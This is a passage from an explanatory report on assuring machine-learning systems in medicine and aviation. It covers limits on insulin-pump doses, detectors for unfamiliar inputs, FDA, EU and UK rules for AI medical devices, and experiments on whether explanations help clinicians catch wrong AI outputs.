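Suppose G is 150, S is 50 and I is 1.2 units. The formula allows 0.4 units. If a network asks for 0.6, the pump delivers 0.4, and glucose should fall no lower than 70, even if the network's reasoning was bad. But if the sensor is faulty and the true level is 110, the same 1.6 units of active insulin would bring the patient down to 30, which is dangerously low. The limit is only as reliable as its inputs, and it would not protect a sleeping patient from this sensor error. A designer could subtract 40 mg/dL from every reading as a precaution, but glucose would then settle 40 mg/dL higher than necessary whenever the sensor was right and the limit determined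 the dose.

Studies show that learned controllers can do well in ordinary use. Pryor and colleagues tested AIDANET, in which a small neural network replaces a conventional control algorithm, on six adults with type 1 diabetes. The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that average glucose was 161.3 mg/dL during a week with AIDANET and 168.0 mg/dL during a week with the participants' usual commercial systems. When participants did not announce meals to AIDANET, their glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL 67.7 per cent of the time.

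As with ACAS Xu, the network was a compressed copy of an existing system. It needed about 11 kilobits of storage, compared with 3,500 for the previous version, and 99 per cent of its small automatic doses were within 0.032 units of the original's. There were no differences when glucose was below 70. This comparison is more informative about safety than the trial, because six people using a pump for a week would probably not reveal a fault that affects each user once a year.

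Other networks perform tasks that no existing algorithm defines as clearly. In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023) tested a system whose network detects when the patient is eating and delivers a dose for the meal. It detected 83.3 per cent of meals, after an average of 25.9 minutes, and 16.6 per cent of its detections were false.

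A fixed limit would protect the patient if the network detected a meal that didn't exist. With a reading of 120 and 0.5 units active, the formula above allows only another 0.5 units, even if the network recommends 4. But the limit would also block most of the dose for a real meal, because the food has not yet raised the glucose reading. To allow the larger dose safely, the monitor would have to determine whether the patient was really eating, which is the network's purpose.

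Some researchers instead try to prove that the controller itself behaves well. In *Intelligent Control with Artificial Neural Networks for Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, de Farias and Bessa (2022) designed a network that keeps adapting to the patient and analysed its stability with Lyapunov's method, which involves showing that a measure of the system's distance from its target shrinks over time. Such a proof can cover a model that changes in use, which testing cannot easily do. But stability alone does not guarantee that glucose never drops below 70 mg/dL on its way to the target.

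### When nobody can write the rule

Every successful example above relies on a rule that engineers could write down, whether as a table, a line on the ground or a glucose level. Goodloe gives the example of a learned autopilot that must stay inside a geofence, a boundary defined by coordinates. A monitor can check the aircraft's position against that boundary throughout the flight. Engineers have no comparable rule for recognising a Persian cat, so a monitor cannot check whether a classifier has identified one correctly. The same problem affects the runway camera and most software that diagnoses disease from images.

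For images, researchers usually verify local robustness. A network N is robust around an image x₀ if

N(x) = N(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ,

meaning that no change smaller than δ alters the label. This is worth knowing, because tiny changes that a person would not notice can make some networks misclassify an image. But the formula doesn't mention the correct label. A pneumonia network that relies on the metal token in the corner of an X-ray could pass easily, since slight changes in brightness leave the token visible. If the original diagnosis is wrong, the proof shows only that it stays wrong for every similar image.

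Limiting the network from outside also helps less here. Engineers can restrict the runway camera to giving warnings, so that it can never steer the aircraft or cancel an alert from the ground radar. This limits the harm from a false detection, but it doesn't help when the camera misses a vehicle. Catching those misses would require a monitor with its own way of detecting vehicles, which engineers would also have to assure.

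Many developers therefore add a detector meant to recognise when distribution shift has produced inputs unlike the training data. One common type records the values that the training images produce in one of the network's inner layers. It measures how far each new image's values are from those and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. Suppose an airline makes 10,000 landings, 10 of them in conditions that the training data did not include. The figures in the table are invented, but the same choice arises with any detector that makes mistakes.

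| Threshold | Unfamiliar landings flagged | Ordinary landings flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 of 10 | 200 of 9,990 | 4% |
| High | 6 of 10 | 20 of 9,990 | 23% |

Even the more sensitive setting misses one unfamiliar landing, and 96 per cent of its alarms are false. Developers can measure the false alarms by running the detector on ordinary landings. The miss rate is much harder to measure, because developers can only test the detector on unusual conditions they have thought of and collected, and the most important ones may be those nobody expected.

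The network can also be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. The camera may correctly detect a van in a sandstorm even if its training images included no sandstorms, but the detector would still raise an alarm. If the camera misses a baggage trailer on a sunny runway that closely resembles its training images, the detector would not raise an alarm.

How much the false alarms matter depends on the fallback. If an alarm only tells the pilots to check the runway themselves, 200 unnecessary alarms in 10,000 landings may be tolerable, although pilots may start to ignore them. In an uncrewed aircraft, each one could cause an abandoned landing, which has its own risks, so the operator would have a strong reason to raise the threshold and accept more misses.

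## What medical regulators ask for

Medical regulators let companies sell opaque models for tasks that nobody can reduce to a written rule, such as finding disease in an image. In effect, they accept such a model if its maker documents what it is for, how well it performs and where it may fail, and controls later changes. They don't ask for a proof of what the network will do on every input, and they rarely insist on a model that a doctor can follow.

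For some software that advises doctors, US law makes the quality of the explanation a factor in whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, reviews the product at all.

### When an explanation removes the need for review

In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* sets out the four criteria software must meet to be excluded. It must not analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace from a heart monitor. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines. Its purpose must be to support a health professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently instead of relying mainly on the software.

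In non-binding guidance, the FDA (2026) recommends ways for a maker to meet the independent-review criterion. The maker should name the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how it developed the algorithm, what data it used and how the algorithm performed in clinical studies. The software should also show relevant facts about each patient, such as missing or unexpected values.

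The table applies the criteria to two of the FDA's examples. One product estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems, and the other suggests what to do after a yearly mammogram.

| Criterion | Heart-risk score | Mammogram follow-up tool |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis of images or signals | Met: uses weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test result | Met: uses the written mammogram report, not the image |
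| Works with medical information | Met | Met |
| Supports a professional's decision | Gives only one output, which the FDA tolerates if no other is clinically appropriate | Met: gives a list of options |
| Professional can review the basis | Met, if the maker discloses enough | Not met |
| Outcome | FDA does not enforce the device rules | FDA regulates it as a device |

The mammogram tool's maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and clearly identified its users and patients. But doctors could not find out which items in the records the software used, or which had most influenced a recommendation. The maker also did not say whether the development and validation data were independent, or how the cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity. If it disclosed all this, the tool might escape regulation without any change to the model.

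Urgency can also change whether the FDA regulates software. The agency would regulate the heart-risk score if it predicted problems within the next 24 hours, and it regulates software that raises an alarm for sepsis. It reasons that a doctor who must act immediately is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued the revised guidance on 6 January and a minor correction on 29 January. The law firm Covington says the 2022 version seemed to require software to list several options even if only one made clinical sense. The FDA now won't regulate software that gives a single option in those cases if it meets the other criteria, but it hasn't defined when only one option is appropriate. Cooley, another law firm, says some risk scores can now avoid regulation too.

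Other changes have less practical effect. The FDA now considers urgency mainly under the criterion about independent review, instead of the one about supporting a professional's decision. It also moved its discussion of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. Cooley criticises the agency for still supporting this concern with a single paper from 2004. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* (2026), the FDA softened its transparency advice, so a maker's summary of its method need only be detailed enough for the intended professional to understand the basis of the recommendation.

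The FDA made these changes without first asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call this unusual for revisions of this size. The agency's commissioner presented the changes as a way to promote AI, but Covington points out that the FDA still doesn't explain how an AI product could meet the criteria.

An opaque network could probably qualify in some cases. Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* reports that the FDA looks at whether the professional can understand the basis of a recommendation, regardless of the technique that produced it. Caruana's additive pneumonia model would easily pass this test if its use were not urgent, because a doctor can see how much each fact adds to the risk. The maker of an opaque network could offer only a list of the inputs that a method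 such as SHAP rates most influential. Rudin would object that this list may misrepresent the network's calculation, and the FDA has not said whether such a list would be enough.

Awkwardly, the rule may also exempt a simple risk score from FDA review because doctors can follow every step, even if the score was built from adults' records and is sold for use with children. Doctors would then have to notice that mismatch themselves from the maker's description of the data. By contrast, a network that reads chest X-rays remains a regulated device however well its maker explains it, because it analyses images.

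### What the FDA asks about a regulated device

The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The agency's main advice to manufacturers is in its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which covers a device from its design to its withdrawal from use.

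The FDA accepts that many models are opaque and may rely on correlations with no plausible biological cause. In response, it asks makers to give users better information and to test performance in more detail. For a network that detects pneumonia in X-rays, the maker would describe where the training images came from, how many there were, which patients they showed and how experts decided which patients had pneumonia. The data should represent the people and hospitals the device is meant for.

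The maker then has to validate the device, which means providing objective evidence that it consistently meets the requirements for its intended use. Machine-learning developers often use "validation" for tests that help them tune a model, and the FDA asks them not to use the word that way in their applications. The difference matters because a network usually scores better on images its developers used to tune it than on new ones.

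The FDA also asks for separate results for each important group of patients, each site and each type of equipment. Separate results for each site would have revealed much of the problem with the pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues studied, because its combined score was much higher than its score at either of the hospital systems it was trained on.

Every result should come with a confidence interval, which shows how uncertain the result is when the subgroup is small. If a device finds pneumonia in 45 of 50 affected children, its measured sensitivity is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 78 to 97 per cent. If it finds 450 of 500, the interval narrows to about 87 to 93 per cent. A maker could therefore report results for every subgroup and still leave doctors unsure whether the device works for some of those groups.

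For transparency, the FDA says the label should state that the device uses AI and explain its inputs, output, degree of automation and known limitations. For example, if the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, users should know this when the model suggests that diagnosis. The FDA also suggests a model card, a short summary of a model's purpose and performance, but asks for only a high-level description of the network's design in the label. If the device displays heatmaps, the maker should explain them. This could tell a radiologist what the colours mean, but would not establish that the heatmap reflects what the network did.

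The maker also has to plan for changes after release. If a hospital replaces its X-ray machines, for example, the network could become less accurate on the new images without anyone noticing. Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, warned at a conference that models can become less accurate over time (MedTech Dive, 2026). She also said that developers must train AI on data that reflect the intended patients and should validate it in that population.

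The FDA still hasn't finalised the draft. The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it as a second-tier priority. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that on 1 October 2026 the FDA moved it to the top tier for the next 12 months. Even the final version's recommendations won't be binding, so a maker may use another method if it satisfies the law.

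### Approving a retraining plan in advance

A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's agreement before significantly changing a device. This is a problem for machine learning, because developers can often improve a model by retraining it on new data. In 2022 Congress therefore authorised predetermined change control plans, in which the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan along with the original device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI in August 2025.

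Suppose a company sells a network that detects fluid around the lungs, and the FDA has cleared it for X-ray machines from two manufacturers. The company wants to add machines from a third. Its plan allows it to retrain the network on images from the new machines, but not to change the network's design or purpose. It must then test each retrained candidate on images from hospitals that supplied no training data. The table gives invented results for two candidates.

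| Test | Limit in the plan | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity on the new machines | At least 90% | 93% | 95% |
| Sensitivity on the original machines | At least 91% | 92% | 88% |
| Specificity on all machines | At least 85% | 87% | 88% |
| Result | | May be released | Rejected |

Candidate B does better on the new machines but has become worse on the original ones. The company can release candidate A once it has updated the label and notified users as the plan requires. If the company wanted the network to detect tumours as well, or to issue reports without a radiologist, it would have to submit a new application.

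A good plan also has to allow for chance. If the company measured sensitivity on 1,000 images that show fluid, the formula for test sets gives a margin of 3.9 percentage points, so Candidate A's true sensitivity on the original machines could be below 91 per cent, although it passed with 92. The plan could prevent this by applying the limit to the lower end of the confidence interval. It should also restrict how often the company can reuse the test images, because if the company tests enough candidates on the same images, one may pass by luck.

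Aviation is stricter about retraining. The FAA expects each new version of a learned component to go through safety assurance before it flies. Under a change control plan, the FDA approves the test, and the company later applies that test to a model the agency has never examined. Such a plan is a reasonable way to approve narrow changes with clear limits, but it depends heavily on the quality of the test.

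### Clearance by similarity

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, which is meant for moderate-risk products. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, based on its purpose, technology and performance tests. The FDA can accept an AI device as equivalent to one without AI if, among other conditions, it has the same purpose and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

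Critics object that this process compares a device with its predecessor without necessarily showing that either helps patients. A maker can often test scan-reading software on stored images, which shows whether it finds disease but not whether doctors who use it treat patients better. The MASAI trial went further by also counting the cancers that doctors found after screening.

Small losses could also add up from one generation of devices to the next. Suppose the first device detects 90 per cent of cases, and regulators accept each new one if it is no more than two percentage points worse than the last. The fifth successor could detect only 80 per cent and still be "equivalent" to its predecessor. The FDA could prevent such a decline by requiring every device to meet a fixed minimum.

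Similarity is also weaker evidence for neural networks than for simpler products. D'Amour and colleagues found differences between near-identical networks, so two networks that read scans may look equivalent on ordinary images while one of them fails on images from an unfamiliar scanner.

Recent FDA decisions give critics more grounds for objection. According to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026), on 7 January the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Its plans for fiscal 2026 listed two other guidance documents as still "under construction", one on when 510(k) applications should include clinical data and one on how manufacturers should choose the older device for comparison.

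The FDA asks for evidence that matches a device's risk. A high-risk device needs full approval based on clinical evidence, and the agency can ask for more information about any device it reviews. Makers must also follow quality rules and report injuries after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that some people consider the FDA's existing powers adequate. It also notes that an exemption from 510(k) review had been under consideration for several types of AI radiology device.

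This reply is convincing for a tool that measures an organ on a scan, since a radiologist can check the measurement. It is less convincing when the benefit depends on how doctors respond to the output, because a test on stored images doesn't measure their response. It also depends on someone detecting problems after release. In September 2025 the FDA was still asking the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in use, and Congress has since ordered the agency to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee them.

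For generative AI, which can produce text and answer open-ended questions, the FDA may rely even more on evidence gathered after release. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the agency had authorised any generative AI device. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to regulate such devices. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) reports that the agency is considering competence tests inspired by how hospitals assess doctors, followed by a trial in realistic conditions. The agency might accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

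Goodloe's objection to licensing networks the way pilots are licensed also applies to medicine, since doctors spend years working under supervision. The realistic trial and later monitoring could serve as a kind of apprenticeship, but only if experienced doctors review enough of the system's work.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In the EU, a medical AI product must comply with both medical device law and the AI Act. Under the Medical Device Regulation, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment must be assessed by an independent organisation called a notified body. The maker must also provide a clinical evaluation and monitor the device after release. Under the AI Act, a device that needs such an assessment counts as high-risk if the AI is the device itself or one of its safety components.

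The AI Act does not ban opaque models from high-risk uses, but it sets several duties for their makers:

- **Transparency:** Users must be able to interpret the output and use it properly, with instructions that cover the system's accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks.
- **Human oversight:** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, and override or stop the system.
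- **Accuracy:** The system must perform consistently and at a suitable level throughout its life, and the maker must state how it measured this.

For a scan reader, these duties resemble the FDA's requests for labels and subgroup results, but in the EU they are legal requirements. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some important decisions based on AI. This right covers a separate list of high-risk uses, including emergency triage, so it does not automatically apply to every medical device.

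A maker can combine much of the work for the two laws. The same notified body can assess a device under both, and one set of technical documents can cover both. The AI Act also has a counterpart to the American change control plan. If a system keeps learning after release, it does not need a new assessment for changes that the maker specified in advance and the notified body has already assessed.

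The EU has postponed these duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports new dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date, previously 2 August 2027, is for AI in products with their own safety laws, and the original Act lists medical devices among these. Medical AI is still regulated during the delay because the Medical Device Regulation already applies.

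In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to the part of the AI Act that covers aviation. Most of the Act's duties would then no longer apply directly to devices, and the EU would have to build them into medical device rules, as EASA is doing for aircraft.

The UK has no separate law for medical AI. Its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), applies the general rules for medical devices. Since June 2025, makers in Great Britain have had stronger duties to monitor products in use. The MHRA has worked with the FDA and Health Canada on shared principles for change control plans. In 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that British and American regulators were still discussing how to adapt their rules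 to generative AI in October 2026.

### Surveillance in place of learning assurance

Medical regulators ask about training data, but they ask less than EASA does about how the model learned from that data. EASA requires a generalisation bound, and the FDA has no equivalent. The FDA also lets opaque networks help diagnose fatal diseases, whereas EASA still keeps learned components out of the most critical aircraft functions.

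When an AI misreads a scan, it usually harms one patient. A doctor often checks the output, and hospitals have large archives of scans for testing. Medical regulators can therefore accept some uncertainty before release and rely on surveillance afterwards to find remaining problems.

Surveillance works only if someone collects enough cases. Suppose a hospital uses a network on 10,000 scans a year, 100 of which show a particular disease, and the network normally misses 10 per cent of these. After the hospital changes scanners, the miss rate rises to 15 per cent. The hospital would then expect 15 missed cases a year instead of 10, but even at the old rate it would see 15 or more in about 7 per cent of years. If the maker combined data from 20 such hospitals, the expected number would rise from 200 to 300, an increase that chance would be very unlikely to produce.

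The hospitals would also have to find out which diagnoses the network had missed, and some might not become apparent for years. Waiting for such evidence is much more dangerous with an insulin pump, because the first sign of a rare fault could be a patient's death.

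## Do explanations help clinicians and pilots catch a wrong output?

Medical and aviation regulators both expect people to notice when a model is wrong. The FDA leaves some advisory software unregulated partly because doctors can review the basis of its advice, and EASA wants pilots to get explanations they can use in flight. But Ghassemi warns that explanations may cause more mistakes.

If explanations help, as their supporters claim, people who see them should accept more of the correct outputs and reject more of the wrong ones than people who see the same outputs alone. Sceptics expect that people will reject no more of the wrong outputs, and may accept more of them, because an explanation makes any output more convincing. Greater trust is consistent with either view. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that dermatologists trusted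 a system more when it gave explanations, but that alone doesn't show that they caught its errors.

Researchers measure appropriate reliance on an AI by asking people for an answer before and after showing them the AI's. They count how often people who were initially wrong switch to a correct AI answer, and how often people who were initially right keep their answer when the AI is wrong. People with a strong automation bias, who rely too much on the computer, adopt nearly all the correct advice but also give up their own correct answers when the advice is wrong.

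### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

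Each clinician judged two cases alone and six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations marked on the images. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
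|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations reduced the damage from the biased model by an estimated 2.3 points (calculated before rounding), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Explanations may therefore help modestly, but this result makes it unlikely that they undo most of the harm.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that these explanations showed the biased models using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians, who were judging one patient at a time, still mostly did not benefit from them. A developer auditing the model could have found the fault from such images, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the COVID-19 networks.

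### Small gains on average

Later work also found that explanations help people little beyond the prediction itself. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined experiments from 27 articles in which people chose between set options, in medicine and other fields. People with explained AI did better than people without any AI, but only slightly better than people who saw only the AI's prediction. The second comparison covered 7,706 participants. The type of explanation made no significant difference, and the studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains.

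*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 per cent without AI to 87.7 per cent when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5 per cent when they also saw a heatmap. The second increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons always saw the heatmap last, so some of that increase could have come from looking at the scan a third time.

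A study of insulin dosing had a similar result. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians reviewed the records of 40 patients without AI, with a recommended dose, and with a dose and an explanation. Their decisions improved slightly, but the improvement was not significant. A study with only eight clinicians would probably have missed anything except a large effect.

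Some studies have found that explanations help. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports more accurate diagnoses with explainable AI. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays with one of three kinds of explanation or none. Written explanations led them to rely too much on the AI, but text combined with a heatmap was the most useful. The benefit depended on whether the explanation was as correct as the diagnosis. An explanation full of mistakes did harm when the diagnosis was right.

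In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each type of explanation, and about half trusted the incorrect ones. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses. Even with the best format, a box around the abnormality with a written report, 32 per cent of diagnoses were false and another 20 per cent were partly false.

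### Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning

Large language models can explain a diagnosis in ordinary sentences, which a doctor may find easier to check than a heatmap. The best recent evidence for this is *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026). They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, an older model. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan.

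| | Diagnosis only | List of five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first answer correct | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working alone | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning beat the plain diagnosis by 7.2 points, although the confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's mistakes. However, the last row of the table shows that radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as without it, which does not support that conclusion.

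The gain from step-by-step reasoning must have come mainly from something other than radiologists catching errors. GPT-4 was right on one more case in 20 when it had to reason step by step, and radiologists were also somewhat more likely to accept its correct answers. In the cases where every format was equally right or equally wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant, though a separate analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the diagnosis and explanation still favoured it. The experiment is good evidence that format matters, especially that lists can mislead, but weak evidence that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists notice errors.

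### When a citation supports a wrong answer

A doctor can also check advice against its sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the assistant's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answers.

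The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They adopted correct advice in 64.3 per cent of cases where they had been wrong and resisted incorrect advice in 64.6 per cent of cases where they had been right, though these averages combine results that differed widely.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
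|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, assistant right: adopted the correct answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, assistant wrong: kept the correct answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The bottom row contains only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign the support at random. Some wrong answers may have been more tempting than others, which would make physicians more likely both to see support for them and to accept them. A comparison group of physicians who saw the answer without its citations could have separated these effects, but the experiment did not include one.

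The citations helped indicate whether an answer was right. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, the assistant was right 92.9 per cent of the time when most of them judged that at least one source supported its answer, and 65.8 per cent of the time otherwise. But these percentages also imply that a doctor who accepted every supported answer would have accepted 11 of the assistant's 24 wrong answers.

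### Lay people, family doctors and students

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested four displays on people with different levels of training. They asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether each of 12 skin photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and some groups also saw a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation. The table shows how much the AI changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

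| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Every explanation increased both the benefit of correct advice and the harm of wrong advice. This would happen if explanations made people follow the AI more often without helping them tell when to follow it. Written explanations still gave the best overall accuracy, because the AI was usually right. If the effects stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, written explanations would give better overall accuracy than the prediction alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58 per cent of the time. Reporting only overall accuracy can therefore favour the explanation that is worst for catching errors.

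The 153 primary care physicians in a second experiment had the harder task of naming the disease from a photograph. They gained the most from the plain prediction (25.8 points) and the least from written explanations (17.7 points), but the difference was not significant. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, and Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians caught the AI's errors.

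That conclusion is too strong. The physicians were right only 11.5 per cent of the time without AI, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could change. Other experiments suggest that wrong advice can mislead experts too. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists started at 63 per cent accuracy, which rose by 3 per cent with correct advice and fell by 7 per cent with incorrect advice.

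Training in AI does not seem to be enough for clinicians to catch wrong outputs either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received error-free suggestions.

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied 111 medical students. Misleading explanations significantly reduced the students' accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

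### Why a wrong output can look well explained

An explanation helps someone catch errors only if it looks different when the output is wrong. Many methods give no reason to expect this, because they start from the output and produce an explanation to fit it. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a language model wrote justifications for the predictions of a separate image network. In one case, the network had misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and the language model wrote that one half did not match the other, a standard warning sign of melanoma. Such moles can look irregular, and the mismatch was real, so a lay person who compared the text with the photograph could easily have become more convinced that the mole was melanoma.

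Fluent text can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. When the AI was wrong, written explanations weakened the link between lay people's confidence and their accuracy. The same kind of text strengthened that link for the physicians. Xu suggests that clinicians check an explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people use it to form their first opinion.

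Heatmaps fail in another way, by leaving the clinician to guess what the network detected. A highlighted patch near the ribs could mean the network detected diseased lung or thin bone.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses creates an illusion of completeness, so doctors stop looking for others.

Checking a long explanation also takes time, because a doctor may have to repeat much of the work that the software was supposed to save. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, reports that in some of them people relied too much on AI when explanations were highly reassuring or time was short.

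### Uncertainty, similar cases and warnings

A model can output a confidence score instead of an explanation. This could help more, because a well-designed score should be lower when the model is more likely to be wrong. In Chapagai and colleagues' X-ray networks, the confidence score separated correct flags from false ones better than the heatmap did. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* also lists certainty signals among the features linked to better-judged trust.

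The direct evidence for displaying a model's confidence is more limited. Xu and colleagues showed it to every group, so we can't tell from their experiment what it added. Even with this display, lay people's accuracy fell by 14.6 points when the AI was wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5 per cent of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0 per cent of the time when it did not. The AI's developers now plan to display certainty beside each label. But a network that has learned a shortcut may be highly confident for a bad reason, and the display would then make the error more convincing.

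Showing similar past cases encourages people to compare images themselves. Among the lay participants, its effects fell between those of heatmaps and text, so it did not solve the problem either. The software chose images with the same label as its prediction, so a wrong prediction came with examples that seemed to confirm it. Also showing the closest cases from the alternative diagnosis might help people notice the mistake.

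A warning that an input differs from the model's training data would give the doctor a reason to be careful before considering the model's answer. It would be useful when a hospital buys a new scanner, but it would not have exposed Jabbour and colleagues' biased model if the patients resembled those in the training data.

Designers can also change when users see the AI's answer. Xu and colleagues recommend that users commit to their own diagnosis first. When physicians instead saw the AI's answer and a written explanation first, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 points. But the order made no significant difference to final accuracy, and Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved diagnosis while late ones had little effect. Both results make sense if early advice has more influence, which helps when the advice is right and hurts when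 it is wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have run a randomised trial of prompts meant to make doctors less likely to defer to AI advice (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*).

### Pilots and air traffic controllers

For air traffic control, the question was still open in 2026. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) describes plans for laboratory experiments and large simulations with experienced controllers. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) finds that controllers continually assess how far they can trust colleagues, institutions and tools, but leaves to future work how transparency techniques could help controllers understand an AI agent.

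*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) cites interviews and design studies with pilots, and an experiment that used brain recordings to measure how mental workload and explanations affect appropriate reliance. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) concerns support that helps pilots work towards a decision instead of giving them a finished recommendation to check.

The medical results do not apply directly in a cockpit. A radiologist can put a difficult scan aside, but pilots on final approach have no time to write down their own judgement before looking at the display.

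Explanations also cover only what a system reports. If the runway camera falsely reports a vehicle, a box around empty asphalt could help the pilots recognise the mistake. Missing a baggage trailer is more dangerous, but then the display shows no box and there is nothing to explain. To help pilots catch a miss, the display would have to show which parts of the runway the camera can currently see well, for example by marking the area hidden by glare.

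The right amount of reliance also differs, because pilots who obey a false alert abandon a landing they could have completed, while those who overrule a true one may hit the vehicle. An explanation that encouraged pilots to question alerts could therefore make landings less safe, even if it helped them reject more false alarms.

### Experiments closer to practice

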